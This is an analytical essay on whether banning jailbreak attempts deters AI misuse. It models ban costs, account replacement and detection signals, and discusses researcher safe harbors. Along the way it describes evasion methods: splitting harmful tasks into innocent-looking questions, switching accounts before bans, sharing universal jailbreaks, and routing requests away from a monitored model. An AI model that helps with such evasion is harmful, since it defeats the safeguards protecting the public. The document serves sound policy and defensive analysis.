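The paper's equation for R<sub>none</sub> mistakenly uses p<sub>pre</sub>, the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. Under the paper's definitions, it should use p<sub>none</sub>. With the printed equation, the developer would subtract the risk of an assistant without safeguards from the risk of one with them. The result could never be above zero, so every assistant with safeguards would appear harmless.

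One more equation brings in the safeguards:

p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the model has answered, Q is the number of requests a person would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time spent getting past safeguards to obtain those r answers. Someone with r answers is as close to success as they would be with r answers from an unprotected model, but took E(r) longer to get there. Bans affect the result only by increasing E(r).

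### A worked example

Suppose a project requires 50 answers and an unprotected model would supply five a day, so the work would take 10 days. Getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, or 25 days. The developer also closes the abuser's account after every fifth answer, and each account takes a day to replace. The ten bans add 10 days, bringing the total from 35 days to 45.

For simplicity, suppose that anyone who lasts to the end succeeds and anyone who stops earlier fails. Suppose also that persistence follows an exponential distribution, so people who are still trying have the same chance of giving up each day. If the average person lasts M days, the share who last at least t days is e<sup>−t/M</sup>. These figures are invented.

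| Average persistence | Time to replace an account | Finish without bans | Finish with bans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1 day | 17.4% | 10.5% | 39% |
| 20 days | 1 hour | 17.4% | 17.0% | 2% |
| 200 days | 1 day | 83.9% | 79.9% | 5% |
| 200 days | 1 hour | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.2% |

When persistence follows an exponential distribution, the percentage reduction depends only on the days that bans add divided by the average persistence. Ten added days are half the less patient group's average persistence, but only a twentieth of the more patient group's. This result matches the critics' point about determined abusers.

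The time needed to replace an account matters just as much. If it falls from a day to an hour, bans do almost nothing even against the less patient group, and the developer would need 240 bans to cause the same delay as ten did before. A developer that bans people constantly but lets them sign up again in minutes is therefore in the second row of the table.

The percentages also make the two groups look more different than they are. Out of 10,000 people who start in each group, one-day bans stop 684 in the less patient group and 409 in the more patient one. Most of the less patient group would have given up anyway because of the other safeguards, so there are fewer left for bans to stop. Even with the bans, 7,985 of the more patient group still finish.

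Bans look more effective when the comparison includes what people could do without AI. Suppose the same project would take 60 days without a model. In the less patient group, 498 out of 10,000 would finish it anyway. A safeguarded model adds 1,240 to that number without bans and 556 with them. Bans therefore remove 55% of the harm the model adds, although they reduce completed attempts by only 39%.

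The model saves this abuser 50 days of work, but the safeguards and bans add back 35. If each account took two and a half days to replace, the abuser would save no time by using the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts could sometimes make this comparison directly. The developer has little need for the equations if jailbreaking clearly takes longer than the model's help would save.

By the same reasoning, a ban causes less delay for someone who can switch to another model. Nobody will spend two and a half days replacing an account if they could do the work that afternoon with another company's model, which Timm and colleagues could jailbreak for under $600 in most domains. The equations don't account for switching, because they assume that a novice makes the same requests in the same order to the same assistant. A developer that used them alone would overestimate the benefit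 of its bans.

An hour's delay also matters more when the jailbreak itself is quick. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at AISI, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours for the second. On one model, they needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but around 10 minutes for other harms. An hour spent replacing an account adds little to a seven-hour jailbreak but is six times as long as a 10-minute one. Bans could therefore be the larger obstacle where a model's other safeguards are weak, as long as the developer still notices the abuse.

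### Bans as a charge on volume

Bans affect large operations in a way that doesn't depend on anyone losing patience. If each attempt carries a small chance of a ban, the expected number of accounts lost is roughly

accounts lost = attempts × chance of a ban per attempt

An operation that makes 2,000 attempts with a 1% chance of a ban each time will lose about 20 accounts. If each account costs $5, slightly more than the highest average price for a phone check in the Cambridge index, the operation loses $100. If the developer also required a $100 deposit for each account and kept it after a ban, the operation would lose another $2,000.

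| | Attempts | Accounts lost | Cost at $5 each | Lost deposits at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few questions | 5 | 0.05 | $0.25 | $5 |
| The 50-answer project, at 20 tries per answer | 1,000 | 10 | $50 | $1,000 |
| A fraud operation | 2,000 | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
| An exhaustive search for a universal jailbreak | 198,000 | 1,980 | $9,900 | $198,000 |

The last row uses the number of attempts from a real test. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defenses over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If an outsider made as many attempts, with a 1% chance of a ban on each and an hour needed to replace each banned account, replacing accounts would take about 1,980 hours, longer than the testing itself.

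Timm and colleagues leave the cost of lost accounts out of their estimates, which multiply the number of attempts by what the developer charges for each one. They assume an attacker who first tries a jailbreak on eight requests and then confirms it on about 100 more. Even someone whose first idea worked would therefore make more than 100 attempts and could expect to lose about one account. Losing a $5 account would add little to the cost of a jailbreak, but losing a large deposit would add much more.

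A ban in effect adds a cost to every attempt, 5 cents in the table or $1.05 if the developer requires a deposit. A fraudster who makes 50 cents per attempt would still profit at 5 cents but would lose money at $1.05. Someone who wants to build a weapon values each answer much more and would pay either amount. Bans therefore work best against abuse that earns little per attempt and depends on repetition, such as spam and routine fraud.

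*Security Without Detection* (2025), a paper on protecting small networked devices, describes a similar limit. It proposes requiring the attacker to do some computing work for every connection attempt. The scheme relies on attackers needing many tries, and the paper concedes that it would not deter someone who needs only one, or a state for which extra attempts are almost no burden.

Bans can also limit the size of an operation that never runs out of money. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns the copying of models by training others on their answers, the number of questions an attacker can ask depends on money, usage quotas, rate limits, enforcement of the terms of service, and skill at getting around all of these. Suppose an operator can open 10 accounts a day, each lasts a week before it is banned, and each can send 200 requests a day.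 The operator will have about 70 working accounts at any time and can send 14,000 requests a day. If the developer starts finding the accounts in half the time, those figures fall to 35 accounts and 7,000 requests.

This is the best case for bans against a determined abuser, because the operator loses half the operation even after replacing every account. But it helps only when the harm grows with the number of requests, so cutting 14,000 requests a day to 7,000 would not stop someone who needs 50.

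### Accounts that share a phone number

The $5 price per account may overstate what an attacker pays when buying in bulk. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) studied defenses that require something costly, such as a phone number, for each new identity. One phone number can often verify several accounts, so each account costs less than the full price of a number. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that multiplying the price of one account by the number of accounts overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The 20 lost accounts might therefore cost between $23 and $63, not $100.

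In their basic model, g accounts cost g × (K + c) if each needs its own phone number, where K is the price of a number and c is any other cost per account. If up to m accounts can share a number, the cost falls to K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, if a number costs $4, each account costs another $1, and five accounts can share a number, twenty accounts cost $36 instead of $100.

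Requiring something more expensive can raise the price per account more for honest people than for abusers. If the price of a number doubled to $8, someone with a single account would pay $9 instead of $5, while the abuser with 20 accounts would pay only 80 cents more for each. If the developer instead allowed just one account per number, the abuser's cost would go back up to $100 and the honest user would still pay $5. Maleki and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A strict enough limit on sharing removes the attacker's discount without raising the price for anyone who needs one identity, so it is one of the few ways to strengthen bans at no extra cost to researchers.

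Their model covers simultaneous accounts but not what happens to a phone number after a ban. If the developer blocks the number as well as the account, an abuser can lose all five accounts on it at once. Abusers therefore have to choose between cheap accounts that the developer can link to each other and expensive ones that it can't.

### Jailbreaks that other people have already found

The worked example assumes that each abuser has to get past the safeguards alone. In practice, one person can find a universal jailbreak and share it, so others don't have to search for their own. If that person lost ten $5 accounts over 1,000 attempts, and 500 people then used the jailbreak, the bans would have cost $50 in total, or 10 cents per user.

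Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that made a model's safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because harmful projects take novices a long time even with full help. The developer in their example promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. But they assume that the release doesn't lead more people to start harmful projects. If news of the jailbreak attracted new abusers, the developer could have less time.

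Whether bans still help during those months depends on how the developer detects abuse. In the worked example, 10.5% of the less patient group finish the project before the release. Suppose the shared jailbreak then cuts the time spent getting past safeguards from 25 days to one. If the developer keeps banning the abuser after every fifth answer, the project takes 21 days, and 35% of that group finish. If the jailbreak also hides the requests from the developer, there are no bans, the project takes 11 days, and 58% finish.

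The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe would probably struggle to ban people whose jailbreaks succeed, because it uses the same filters to block harmful requests and to log them. A jailbreak that gets past the filters leaves no record to justify a ban. A developer could reduce this problem by rechecking conversations later, with slower and more thorough tools than it can use while a customer is waiting.

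Sharing a jailbreak also helps the developer find it. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. Timm and colleagues expected attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers fix the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. A jailbreak copied from a forum may therefore no longer work, but someone who can adapt it still avoids much of the search.

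When attackers share a jailbreak, one fix stops everyone who uses it. Missing a researcher's report therefore hurts the developer more than closing accounts slowly, which supports the critics of bans.

### Projects that need only a few answers

Bans have the least effect on harms that require little help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can lead to serious harm, or when the harm follows too quickly for the developer to react. In the table above, someone who asks five questions has a 95% chance of never losing an account, even if the developer treats all five as suspicious.

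Real attackers may ask questions that don't look suspicious. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, whose questions to ChatGPT included how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A developer that banned people for such questions would lose many ordinary customers.

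Brown and colleagues tested an attack that splits a harmful task into questions that each seem innocent. On 50 difficult biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When the researchers split the questions up and had a weaker model assemble the answers, the success rate was about 50%. They recommend judging a user's whole history instead of each request, but this works only if the developer can recognize the user. They acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts to avoid this.

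Abusers who switch accounts before they are banned need more accounts than those who wait for a ban. Suppose a developer bans an account after five suspicious requests. An abuser who makes 50 such requests will use ten accounts if they wait for each ban, or 13 if they switch after every fourth request. But switching early gives the developer less evidence and makes a report to the police less likely, and the three extra accounts hardly matter if accounts are nearly free.

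Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious figures. For bans, that means assuming that abusers can replace accounts quickly. Their own example instead assumes identity checks that make it hard for a novice to return after a ban. The large reductions in the worked example also depend on this assumption, but most users of ChatGPT and Claude have probably never shown an ID.

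### The contract behind a ban

Each of these benefits comes from closing accounts, and its size depends on how often the developer notices abuse, how long an account takes to replace and how much money its owner loses. A sentence in a usage policy changes none of these by itself. If a developer deleted its jailbreak clause but closed the same accounts just as quickly, the reduction would still be 39%.

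The jailbreak clause can still give a developer contractual grounds for a ban. It matters most while an abuser is looking for a jailbreak that works, because requests for harmful help break other rules anyway. A careful abuser could develop a jailbreak on harmless test questions and ask for something dangerous only once it worked. In the worked example, perhaps 950 of the 1,000 attempts would then break only the rule against getting around safeguards. To ban this person early, a developer would have to rely on that clause or on its general power to close accounts.

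A researcher's search could look exactly the same as an abuser's, and may well be larger. Timm and colleagues began by trying 1,500 combinations of techniques on 40 requests each, or 60,000 attempts per model. At a 1% chance of a ban per attempt, an outsider who repeated their test without permission could expect to lose 600 accounts, compared with ten for the abuser who needed 50 answers. Penalties that grow with the number of attempts work well against spammers and people who copy models, but they also heavily penalize anyone who tests safeguards thoroughly. The developer can avoid this only if it can tell the two kinds of search apart.

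## What jailbreak attempts reveal about abusers

A developer that wants to ban abusers early without banning researchers has to tell the two groups apart, even though they search for jailbreaks in similar ways. Defenders of the prohibition argue that jailbreak attempts are useful abuse signals, meaning evidence that someone is misusing an account. How strong this evidence is depends on who else makes such attempts and what else the developer knows about the account.

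### From a blocked request to a closed account

Detection usually starts when a classifier, an AI filter that checks requests and answers, blocks a request. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the blocked request to an older model.

The developer learns very little from one blocked request, so it looks for accounts that accumulate flags. Automated searches for jailbreaks produce many flags because most of the variations they try fail. Other misuse is harder to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

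Investigators then look for links between accounts. One customer had used an account to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic found that the account shared internet connections with a group of accounts it had already banned, and that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Links also matter because a single account may show only harmless work. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance jobs.

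Finally, the developer can ban the accounts it has linked, use what it learned to improve its filters, and warn other companies or the authorities. In the rocket case, Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with public and private partners, but the group had already built simulation tools that didn't rely on Claude.

### Thirty days of records

A developer can connect requests across weeks and accounts only if it stores them. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer products, but it had agreed to keep nothing from some business customers. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began holding those customers' prompts and answers for 30 days too. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled process, for example after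 an automated flag, and the company logs every access in a form that reviewers can't alter.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* connects this policy directly to jailbreaks. The company expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it wanted to be able to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It said that keeping the data had real drawbacks with customers but allowed it to "research and mitigate jailbreaks".

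CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement for some customers less than three months after the launch, following complaints from large companies. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would monitor its most advanced models without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets a business store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software still scans them for patterns of misuse, but it sends the flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would work badly if the customer were the abuser, because the abuser would then receive the warnings. Anthropic offers the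 arrangement only to eligible organizations. Until it is ready, some of them can use the Fable models with no retention at all, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

None of this monitoring requires banning jailbreak attempts. Anthropic became able to monitor business customers better by changing its data policy, and it did not need to change its jailbreak clause.

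### Refused requests that exposed larger operations

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for Claude to help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that might make it more dangerous. They presented the project as civilian research but planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though it had blocked every exchange about the grant.

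The blocked request led investigators to a hidden platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location, relied on a service that kept no records, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and similar research could help produce vaccines. The case is therefore better evidence that monitoring can uncover hidden operations than that it can identify abusers.

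OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Other reports from this user described an effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to harass and silence critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real posts and websites but couldn't confirm all of them. The posts it found against Takaichi had attracted almost no attention.

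In both cases, the users began with a direct request, not a jailbreak, and were refused, so a developer with no jailbreak clause would have had the same evidence. Another case in Anthropic's report fits the defenders' argument better. An AI lab that was copying Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make the model reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A developer that noticed such tests in time could prepare for the campaign, though Anthropic doesn't say when it noticed these.

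Such reports can't show how often an attempt leads to something important. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Another Anthropic study examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Neither publication counts the flags that turned out to be unimportant. The threat report does mention a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

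### Who attempts jailbreaks

The best survey suggests that trying to get around a refusal is common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the final survey covered 906 of these regular users. Around a quarter of the 906 had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. If that share holds for all regular users, about 9% of British adults had tried it.

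Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking much more broadly than most developers would, asking whether people had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused at first. Someone who reworded an innocent medical question might count. People planning a crime also have little reason to admit it in a survey. The result is good evidence that many ordinary users try to get around refusals, but it doesn't show how many abusers there are.

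Interviews with more committed jailbreakers found similar motives. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a demon and bind it*. The interviewees were mainly curious or having fun, and some were concerned about the harm that language models might do. The researchers first recruited the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others, so anyone jailbreaking models in secret to commit fraud had almost no chance of being included.

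Few people seem to work on jailbreaks for long. *Do Anything Now* (2023) identified 803 online accounts that had created or shared jailbreaks, and only 28 of them kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. A developer could therefore use persistence to help rule out people who are merely curious, but not to tell criminals from researchers.

Interest in hacking is also a poor guide to whether someone is attempting a jailbreak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a manual check of chats from two DEF CON hacker conventions and from a site where people shared their strangest ChatGPT conversations. Most were not jailbreak attempts. The users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the model could do, perhaps before attempting a jailbreak.

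None of these studies gives the share of flagged accounts that belong to abusers. A developer could estimate it by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, but no large developer seems to have published an estimate.

### What the prohibition adds to the signal

If the prohibition deters innocent people more than abusers, each remaining attempt is more likely to come from an abuser. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a developer without a prohibition flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreak attempts, of which 9,000 belong to curious users, 900 to researchers and 100 to abusers. If a prohibition deterred 50% of the curious users, 60% of the researchers and 10% of the abusers, the abusers' share of flagged accounts would rise from 1% to about 1.8%.

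| | Without the prohibition | With the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Researchers | 900 | 360 |
| Abusers | 100 | 90 |
| Abusers' share of flagged accounts | 1% | 1.8% |
| Abusers' share after a second sign that is rare among everyone else | 34% | 48% |
| Abusers' share after a second sign that researchers show as often as abusers | 8% | 17% |

A jailbreak attempt alone is weak evidence that a user is an abuser, whether or not attempts are prohibited. Even with the prohibition, more than 98% of flagged accounts belong to people who are not abusers.

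The second sign in the fifth row is 50 times as common among abusers as among everyone else. A link to an account that the developer banned for fraud might be such a sign. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the effect:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (frequency among abusers ÷ frequency among others)

Without the prohibition, the odds that a flagged account belongs to an abuser are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The second sign raises them to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%. With the prohibition, the odds start at 1 to 54 and rise to 50 to 54, a probability of 48%.

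The prohibition multiplies the odds by about 1.8, while the second sign multiplies them by 50. A developer that wants to find abusers will therefore gain much more from learning about its accounts than from forbidding attempts. Still, the improvement from 34% to 48% would be useful, because reviewers would look at about two accounts instead of three for every abuser they found.

Nearly all of the rise in the abusers' share from 1% to 1.8% comes from deterring curious users, because there are so many of them. If the prohibition deterred no researchers, the abusers' share would still reach 1.6%, or 45% among users who also show the rare second sign.

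But curious users are also the least likely to have read the clause. If the prohibition deterred only 10% of them and the other rates stayed the same, the abusers' share would rise from 1% to just 1.05%. The developer would learn almost nothing from that change, and the prohibition would still have discouraged 540 researchers.

An on-screen warning after a blocked request would probably work better than a clause that few people read. If it stopped 90% of curious users, 60% of researchers and 20% of abusers, abusers would make up 6% of those who carried on. But abusers would also learn from the warning that the developer had noticed them.

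### False alarms

The last row of the table shows the result if the second sign doesn't distinguish researchers from abusers. In this case, the sign appears on half of the accounts in both groups but on only 1% of curious users' accounts. Dozens of blocked requests in one day might be such a sign. With the prohibition in place, it would appear on the accounts of 45 abusers, 45 curious users and 180 researchers. A developer that banned all of them would ban four researchers for every abuser.

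Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its account of the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block security testing, including red teaming, until it can better limit access to "known good actors". The same request can come from an attacker or from someone hired to test a company's defenses, so Anthropic has to know who is asking and who authorized the work.

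A larger safety margin may prevent more harm, but it makes each block weaker evidence that the user is an abuser. If a larger margin tripled the number of innocent accounts flagged but caught no more abusers, the abusers' share of flagged accounts in the example would fall from 1% to 0.3%. That would more than cancel the benefit of the prohibition. Developers can reduce the problem by improving their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports changes that make the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Developers can also block cautiously but investigate only the more serious flags.

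Sometimes the flagged account belongs to a victim. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys to attack European political parties and media organizations, and mixed this traffic with the key owners' own. Anyone who looked only at the account could have blamed the owner. Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes.

The most skilled abusers may trigger few flags. Anthropic thinks openly malicious requests often show that someone isn't very sophisticated. It describes two researchers, one working on venoms and the other redesigning toxins, whose projects could have led to either medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that developers also need account information, institutional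 information and stored data. Jailbreak attempts therefore probably reveal careless abusers more often than careful ones.

### Watching before banning

Closing an account may deprive the developer of its best evidence of what the user is doing. If OpenAI had banned the user who asked for help with the smear campaign on the day its model refused, it probably wouldn't have seen the later status reports. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose. But keeping it open also let the user continue using ChatGPT to edit reports about harassing dissidents.

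In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the platform's operator was back within days and was soon using new identities. Anthropic could still learn from what the operator did after the bans. However, the operator changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if forbidden requests reached Claude. As a result, Anthropic could no longer see the requests it most needed to see.

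A developer can partly make up for this by warning its competitors, as Anthropic did, so that they can watch for the same people. A warning won't help if those people move to an open-weight model on their own computers.

Whether to watch an account or ban it depends on how much harm it can do in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operation has 20 accounts, each doing $100 of harm a day, and the developer has found one. If the developer bans that account immediately, the other 19 continue for 60 days before it finds them. If it watches the account for a week, that account does another $700 of harm. But if the investigation exposes the other 19, they stop after seven days instead of 60, which prevents $100,700 of harm. In this example, watching is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.7% chance of exposing them.

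That calculation assumes the banned accounts don't quickly return. It also fits scams and influence campaigns, which do harm gradually, much better than it fits weapons. A lone abuser has no network to expose, and someone who needs one more answer to build a weapon could do far more than $700 of harm in a week. A developer can limit the danger by continuing to block harmful requests while it investigates, but a working jailbreak might get past those blocks. When the developer can't rely on its blocks, it should ban first and accept that it will learn less.

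### A clear ground for acting early

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that the ban is useful once a developer decides to act. It lets the developer warn or suspend someone who is still testing a jailbreak on harmless questions, without proving what that person planned to do next.

The venom and toxin cases support this argument indirectly. Anthropic couldn't establish that either researcher meant to cause harm, but it closed their accounts for using Claude from places where it wasn't available. Because that rule was clear and easy to check, the company could act even though the purpose of the work was uncertain. A jailbreak clause could similarly let it act against a user in a country where Claude is available.

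But a rule that makes bans easier to justify doesn't make them more accurate. If the developer in the example closed every flagged account for breaking the rule, it would close 54 other accounts for each abuser's, including four that belonged to researchers. It would do much better to investigate after an attempt and ban only when it finds a second sign of abuse that researchers don't show. A specific rule may still make the developer's warning easier for a user to understand.

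## Whether researchers can be exempted without sheltering abusers

A developer could exempt researchers from the penalties and keep closing abusers' accounts. Most of the conflict between critics and defenders of the prohibition would disappear if the developer could reliably tell researchers from abusers, but an abuser can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed an exemption of this kind in 2024, and some companies have since adopted parts of it.

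### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer also treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waives any terms of service that would forbid it.

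Under the technical safe harbor, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to reinstate people it has wrongly suspended. It also promises not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return for protection, researchers test only the systems that the policy covers, leave other people's data alone, and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection depends on their conduct, which a reviewer judges afterwards. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company shouldn't have sole discretion over who acted in good faith. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals.

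Neither promise requires a developer to switch off its safeguards, so its filters can keep blocking harmful answers while the researcher tries to get past them. A developer cannot promise that prosecutors will leave a researcher alone, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to deal with criminal liability.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Cohere, another developer, went further at the time by allowing adversarial attacks in its usage policy, as long as users immediately reported any answers that broke the rules and used them only to document the result.

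### The impostor problem

An abuser can type the same prompts as a researcher and, when caught, claim it was research. A promise not to sue helps this impostor very little, because someone using a false name had little reason to expect a lawsuit. The impostor gains more from a promise not to close accounts, which lets them keep trying without having to replace any.

Judging people afterwards also works better for lawsuits than for bans. A court can take months to examine what someone did with a jailbreak, but a developer has to decide whether to ban an account while its owner is still asking questions. If the answers help the owner build a weapon, finding out later that the owner lied is no use.

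The exemption therefore needs conditions that researchers will accept and abusers won't. If c is the cost of meeting the conditions and g is the gain from being exempt, then for researchers (R) and abusers (A)

c<sub>R</sub> < g<sub>R</sub> and c<sub>A</sub> > g<sub>A</sub>

The invented figures from the expected-penalty model illustrate these gains, assuming that the exemption removes all risk of a ban. The researcher would get $1,000 from a jailbreak attempt but is deterred by an expected loss of $2,000, so the exemption is worth $1,000 to them. The determined abuser would make the attempt anyway, so the exemption saves them only their expected loss of $30. The casual abuser, who would otherwise be deterred, gains $20. Any condition that costs researchers less than $1,000 and abusers more than $30 would keep out abusers posing as researchers.

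The gap is this wide because bans hardly hurt the abusers in the example. If every account carried the $500 deposit that Gleave suggested, the exemption would save the determined abuser $330. A developer that makes its bans harder to evade therefore gives abusers more reason to pose as researchers, so it has to tighten the exemption as well. Conversely, critics who think abusers can easily replace their accounts have little reason to worry about impostors, because exempting a few abusers does little damage if bans barely hold them back.

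Someone who wants to build a weapon and has no other source of help might be willing to pay any fee a developer charged for the exemption. The developer would need a condition that this person can't meet, or can meet only by giving up the jailbreak.

### What each condition would cost

A duty to report flaws adds little burden for researchers who meant to report them anyway. It hinders abusers much more, because a developer that receives a working jailbreak can block it. But an abuser could use the jailbreak first and report it later, or report a minor one and keep the best one secret. Most attempts also fail, so even an honest researcher may have nothing to report for weeks. Someone with 1,000 blocked requests and no report could be either an unlucky researcher or an abuser.

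Longpre and colleagues suggest reducing this uncertainty by having researchers register before they start. Researchers would give the developer their names, the API keys they will use, a timeline, and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the developer flagged an account, it would look for a matching registration. It could suspend the account if it found none, or otherwise compare the account's requests with the registered plan. Someone who registered a study of hate speech and then asked about nerve agents would stand out.

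Most employed researchers risk very little by giving their real names, and a real name makes an abuser easier for the police to find, unless the abuser uses someone else's identity. A researcher who lives under a hostile government can risk much more. A stable pseudonym may be enough for less dangerous subjects. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026, which covers ordinary security flaws, requires testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request. An honest tester loses almost nothing by this, while an impostor would be making their own requests easier for the company to monitor. But the policy excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report those by email.

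Sponsorship by a university would probably keep out the most abusers. In the registration scheme, the developer also checks whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, and can contact the researcher's supervisor if it has doubts. Longpre and colleagues expect that asking institutions to stand behind their researchers would "likely rule out the vast majority of malicious actors". This seems plausible because few extortionists could get a head of department to vouch for them. But sponsorship doesn't establish what the work is for. The applicants in the chikungunya case were backed by a military institute.

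Sponsorship is also the hardest condition for unaffiliated researchers to meet, and it fits poorly with the principle that protection should depend on conduct. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, co-wrote the paper and is listed without an institution, so he might have failed the paper's own test.

A refundable deposit for researchers would work differently from the one Gleave proposed for ordinary users. A researcher could put down $500 and get it back unless a review found bad faith. The deposit would outweigh the determined abuser's $30 gain only if the chance of losing it were above 6%. If ordinary accounts also required a $500 deposit, the gain would be $330 and the chance of losing the deposit would have to be above 66%, so the developer would need to catch about two out of three impostors. Students would get their money back, but some wouldn't have $500 to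 spare.

| Condition | Cost to a university researcher | Cost to an unaffiliated researcher | Cost to an abuser | How an abuser might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting flaws | Low | Low | Loss of the jailbreak | Use it first, or report a lesser one |
| Pseudonym on every request | Very low | Very low | Closer monitoring | Do the harmful work from another account |
| Real name | Low | Sometimes high | Greater risk of arrest | Borrow an identity |
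| University sponsor | Low | Often prohibitive | Usually prohibitive | Work for a sponsor |
| $500 refundable deposit | Low | Sometimes prohibitive | Depends on the chance of detection | Behave well until the money is returned |

Based on these ratings, which are judgments, a registered plan, a pseudonym and a duty to report would probably be enough for most subjects. For weapons, where a single impostor could do great harm, a developer would have good reason to ask for a verified name or a sponsor as well. Unfortunately, weapons are probably also the subject with the least outside research.

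Nondisclosure agreements deter researchers more than abusers, because a researcher's career may depend on publishing and an abuser has no plans to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone who said that OpenAI's program for biological jailbreaks was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A limited period of confidentiality gives a developer time to fix the flaw and lets the researcher publish afterward.

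Developers can also reward researchers. In one program, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against unreleased safeguards. Rewards help people who aren't paid a salary for this work, but an abuser could also use a jailbreak and then collect the money. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Its usage policies still forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so testers have to work out which tests count as solicited under the bounty.

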